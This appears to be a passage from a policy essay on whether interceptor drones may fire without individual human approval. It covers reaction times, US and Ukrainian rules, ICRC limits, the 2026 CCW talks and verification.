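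For the same reason, evidence from Ukraine cannot settle whether better defences make a country more aggressive. Smith wrote in May 2026 that more than 1,000 Ukrainian drones had just hit Moscow, at a time when Ukraine's interceptors were performing well. But Ukraine was already under attack and had good reason to strike back even without them.

The war provides even less evidence about escalation between machines, because people still fly most of Ukraine's interceptors and divide up the targets. Russia and Ukraine were also fighting before either had such weapons, so a false alarm there may waste an interceptor but can't start the war, the way it could between two countries at peace.

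## Must interceptors fire without a human decision, and what rules would allow it?

A drone flying at 400 km/h covers 111 metres a second. If radar finds it 10 km away, the defenders have 90 seconds, and if they first notice it at 2 km, they have 18. One person can easily approve firing at one drone in 90 seconds, but this gets harder when many drones arrive together and the same person has to approve firing at each.

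Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to look at a target on the screen and approve an attack on it. To approve attacks on 100 drones that arrive together, an army would need this many operators:

| Distance at detection | Time until impact | Approvals per operator | Operators for 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 270 seconds | 27 | 4 |
| 10 km | 90 seconds | 9 | 12 |
| 2 km | 18 seconds | 1 | 100 |

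The real margin is smaller, because an interceptor drone needs time to launch and fly. If a crew takes a minute to launch against a drone found 10 km away, a 300 km/h interceptor meets it 77 seconds after detection, only 1.4 km from the crew. The operator has those 77 seconds to decide only if the crew launches at once and waits for approval while the interceptor is in the air. That is reasonable, since a mistaken launch wastes at most a $2,000 interceptor. An interceptor cannot stop a drone found 2 km away, because the attack is over before the crew can launch.

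Guns have to deal with drones that get close. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A crew that has to find the target, aim and fire in six seconds has no time to ask for permission.

People can usually approve each interceptor drone's attack individually if the radar has enough range and there are enough operators. Ukraine mostly has enough people already, because each interceptor usually has its own pilot, so 100 pilots can make 100 decisions at once. But armies want interceptor swarms partly so that they need fewer pilots. In any large raid, one operator doing the work of 100 could not approve each attack in time, even against slow drones.

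Automatic firing also doesn't help against a drone that nobody detects. A US Army inquiry found that radar missed the Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays the Associated Press. Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) adds that the drone was jet-powered. Better sensors might have saved those soldiers.

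### Three ways to give permission

A person can approve each target, approve the defence against a whole raid while keeping the right to stop it, or give standing permission for a fixed zone and time. With one operator, 100 drones and 90 seconds, the three work out like this:

| Arrangement | What the operator can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each target | Approve 9 attacks | Nothing attacks the other 91 drones |
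| Approve the raid, with a right to stop | Approve the raid, then check 8 doubtful targets | Nobody looks closely at the other 92 |
| Standing permission | Nothing, since a commander decided earlier | The airspace may have changed since |

The operator's right to stop an attack is most useful if the software picks out the doubtful targets. An operator who tries to watch all 100 attacks has less than a second for each, which is too little time for real supervision. If the software flags the five objects that look least like a Geran, the operator can examine each of them properly. This depends on the software having reliable confidence estimates, because it would not flag an object that it had misidentified with high confidence.

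The operator's ability to stop an interceptor also depends on a radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the interceptor must either break off or carry on. Breaking off lets more attackers through, which rewards the jamming. If the interceptor carries on, it has standing permission to fire when the operator can see least and can no longer stop it.

Standing permission works without a link, but its safety depends on what else is flying. Suppose the software mistakes one harmless aircraft in 100 for an attack drone. On average, it will make one mistake every 50 nights if two harmless aircraft enter the zone each night, and two mistakes a night if 200 enter, as might happen near a busy airport. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so it can use a rule that would be reckless over a country at peace.

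### What armies already allow

Navies accepted automatic defensive fire decades ago. Close-in weapon systems, the radar-controlled guns that protect ships from missiles, can find, track and shoot at a target unaided once the crew has switched them to automatic. *Swords and Shields* lists them, along with active protection systems for vehicles, among the autonomous weapons that armed forces already use for defence. These systems are an imperfect precedent for interceptor drones, because a ship's gun defends a small area around one ship for a few seconds, while an interceptor may fly 25 km over farms and villages.

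The United States has written this precedent into policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from that senior review if they meet all of these conditions:

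- an operator supervises the weapon;
- it selects and attacks materiel, meaning equipment as opposed to people;
- it provides local defence against attacks that are urgent or threaten to saturate the defence;
- it protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

A separate exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general rules on testing and human judgment.

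An interceptor swarm around a staffed air base would easily fit the exemption if an operator could stop it. The directive also allows for "networked defense", in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base it protects. Interceptors protecting an unstaffed electricity substation, a typical Geran target, would not qualify, nor would any swarm with standing permission to fire and nobody watching it. But interceptors protecting an armoured brigade on the attack would qualify, because its vehicles have crews. The exemption depends on danger to American personnel, so it doesn't distinguish reassuring uses of interceptors from threatening ones.

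The directive may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive appears to be public. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, which need a person to choose the target, with operator-supervised ones, which only let a person intervene. The first two interceptor arrangements in the table differ in this way.

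Congress may add rules of its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It would also create a store of data on failures and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, and the administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test them. The Pentagon is also trying to buy defences against drones faster, and a November memo was meant to shorten the approval process (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

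Ukraine's rules and practice are harder to reconcile. The defence ministry requires a person to verify the target, yet the head of Brave1 has said most Ukrainian interceptors do not wait for approval. Either officials treat a decision to launch at a radar track as verification, or they apply the rule less strictly to uncrewed targets.

### Why a drone is an easier target than a person

The laws of war require armed forces to tell military targets from civilian ones, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. These judgments are hardest when the target is a person. A soldier may be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a man with a long object on his shoulder may be a farmer. A Geran drone diving at a power station has nobody aboard who could surrender or be killed, and hesitating to shoot it down mainly endangers the people below.

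The sky is also simpler than a street. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorising fire at the wrong location, which wounded two of the platoon's own soldiers. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all indicated the same target. Ramos concludes that machines should not make such decisions in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in "structured airspace".

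That distinction supports interceptors that attack Gerans at 3,000 m in closed airspace. It gives much less support to interceptors at the front, where thousands of small drones from both armies fly within a few hundred metres of the ground. Attacking "only drones" can still go wrong in four main ways.

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The error was apparently human. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a report, based on three people familiar with early accounts, that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace.

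Aircraft identify one another with a coded radio question and answer. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains that wrong codes or a fault can stop a friendly aircraft from replying, so Western pilots are supposed to look at an aircraft before they fire if they cannot identify it another way. An interceptor drone could apply the same rule with its camera. A fighter is about 19 m long and a Geran-2 is 3.5 m, so software that has a clear picture and knows the distance should rarely confuse them, though it may not get a clear picture at night or in fog.

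Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the person relies on the machine's classification of the target. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, accepted that classification.

**Friendly and civilian drones.** Ukraine sends out long-range drones at night while Russia's come in, and most small drones do not carry an aircraft's identification equipment. CSIS reports that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, helps units track one another's drones and distinguish them from enemy ones. A drone that has lost its link or strayed from its route may still look hostile. Losing a friendly scout drone costs money, but shooting down a cargo drone could leave a wounded soldier without blood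 or medicine. Civilians fly many of the same quadcopters that armies use for scouting, so shape alone cannot show who owns one.

A Geran destroyed over a suburb can drop its warhead on a house. At 111 metres a second, the drone travels more than a kilometre in ten seconds, so delaying the strike by that long could move the crash site from a field to a car park, or the reverse. A person with a map might choose the better moment, but software with data on where people live could do so too, and in less time. A rule for automatic interceptors could forbid strikes over certain areas unless the drone is already diving.

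An interceptor's camera and software could also pick out a target on the ground, such as a truck. *Swords and Shields* warns that an enemy might also manipulate an autonomous weapon into firing on its own side, and notes that stickers on a stop sign have misled a self-driving car. An interceptor that can attack only objects well above the ground limits the harm from both dangers, as long as nobody removes that restriction.

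### How many mistakes are acceptable?

A rule allowing interceptors to fire without a human decision would need a figure for how often the software attacks something harmless. Manufacturers advertise how often their interceptors hit, but no army or company appears to have published the rate of harmless targets attacked for an interceptor drone. *Swords and Shields* explains why a good result in one place may not carry over to another. Software that recognises a tank on a sunny day may fail in fog or snow, or when a tree hides part of the vehicle.

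Showing that mistakes are rare takes many trials. If software is tested on 300 harmless aircraft and attacks none, its makers can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below one in 100. To show that it is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 harmless encounters without a mistake. Those encounters also have to resemble those the interceptor will face in war, including damaged aircraft and drones of types new to the software.

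Ukraine could collect this evidence without letting the software fire. If the software recorded its choice during every piloted interception, engineers could compare it with the pilot's choice and with what the target turned out to be. The Senate committee's proposed store of near misses would serve the same purpose. Comparing the software with people matters because people make errors too, as did the pilot who reportedly shot down the F-15s. A stricter rule could also let more attacks through. Within about a day, defenders in Kuwait shot down three friendly aircraft and failed to stop a drone that killed six people. More caution would have made them less likely to shoot down the aircraft, but it might also have made them less likely to stop the drone, had anyone detected it.

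### How interceptors fare under the Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene in time and switch them off.

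| Proposed limit | Interceptor swarm against Gerans |
|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Passes if testing is good enough and the software does not change itself in use |
| No targeting of people | Passes if it cannot attack crewed aircraft or ground targets |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Passes for Gerans; doubtful for ordinary quadcopters |
| Limited time, area and scale | Passes if a commander sets a zone and hours |
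| Used where civilians are absent | Passes over fields or sea; doubtful over a city, because of debris |
| Human supervision and a way to stop it | Passes with a working link; doubtful under jamming |

The ICRC gives the absence of civilians only as an example of a limit on the situations in which such weapons may be used, so a treaty might word it more loosely. A strict reading would forbid automatic interceptors over the cities that need them most. A more sensible test would weigh the danger from debris against the danger from letting the Geran continue, since it is likely to hit the same city with its warhead intact.

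Under these limits, it would usually be lawful for a person to approve firing on a whole raid at once, with the right to stop the firing. Standing permission to fire would be lawful only if somebody could still cancel it. Neither arrangement needs a special exception for interceptors, because a treaty that restricted targets, places and times would allow most of them while banning swarms that hunt soldiers.

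### What governments decided in 2026

No treaty on autonomous weapons is close. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, has 128 member states. Before its review conference in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 the conference instead gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

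The CCW works by consensus, so any single state can block a decision. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report, says that Britain, France and Germany also resisted binding commitments. In 2022 China proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons, defined by features such as being impossible to stop once started. That ban would not cover any interceptor with an off switch.

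*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold campaigns for a treaty, but the adopted mandate matches this account. For interceptors, the loss of that phrase matters more than the change of verb, because rules can't exempt interceptors from a prohibition that doesn't exist.

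The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted the glass was also half empty, and Brazil's ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Support is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In the autumn of 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states supported a resolution there on autonomous weapons (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). General Assembly resolutions are not binding, however, and the group counted only 98 states at the Geneva conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to one. Løvold argues that governments that want a treaty will now have to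 negotiate it elsewhere. They could then agree on one without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

### Could anyone check an exception for interceptors?

If states did agree that only interceptors may attack without individual approval, inspectors could measure an interceptor's range, speed and explosive charge, and count how many a country keeps near its border. They could not tell from these checks what the software is allowed to attack. CSIS argues that the decision to strike increasingly lies in the software that commands many drones at once. Inspectors might therefore also need access to command-post computers, which few armies would allow in peacetime and none would allow in war.

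Even with full access, an inspection's findings would not stay reliable for long. If a country had secretly loaded ground-attack software onto 1 percent of its interceptors, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But the country could pass the inspection honestly and load the software the following week. A physical lock that stopped the charge from detonating near the ground would take longer to change. Its cutoff height would have to be below 100 m, because some Shaheds fly that low, and an interceptor could still do damage by ramming.

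Checking what interceptors have done is more promising than checking what they could do. When an interceptor hits a ground vehicle, the wreckage can provide evidence, as the missing antenna did in the case of the Zaporizhzhia Molniya. Such evidence could expose a country that broke the rule, but only after the attack, and it would be most useful for identifying weapons with no link at all. An antenna in the wreckage would show that somebody could have stopped the drone, but not that anybody was watching.
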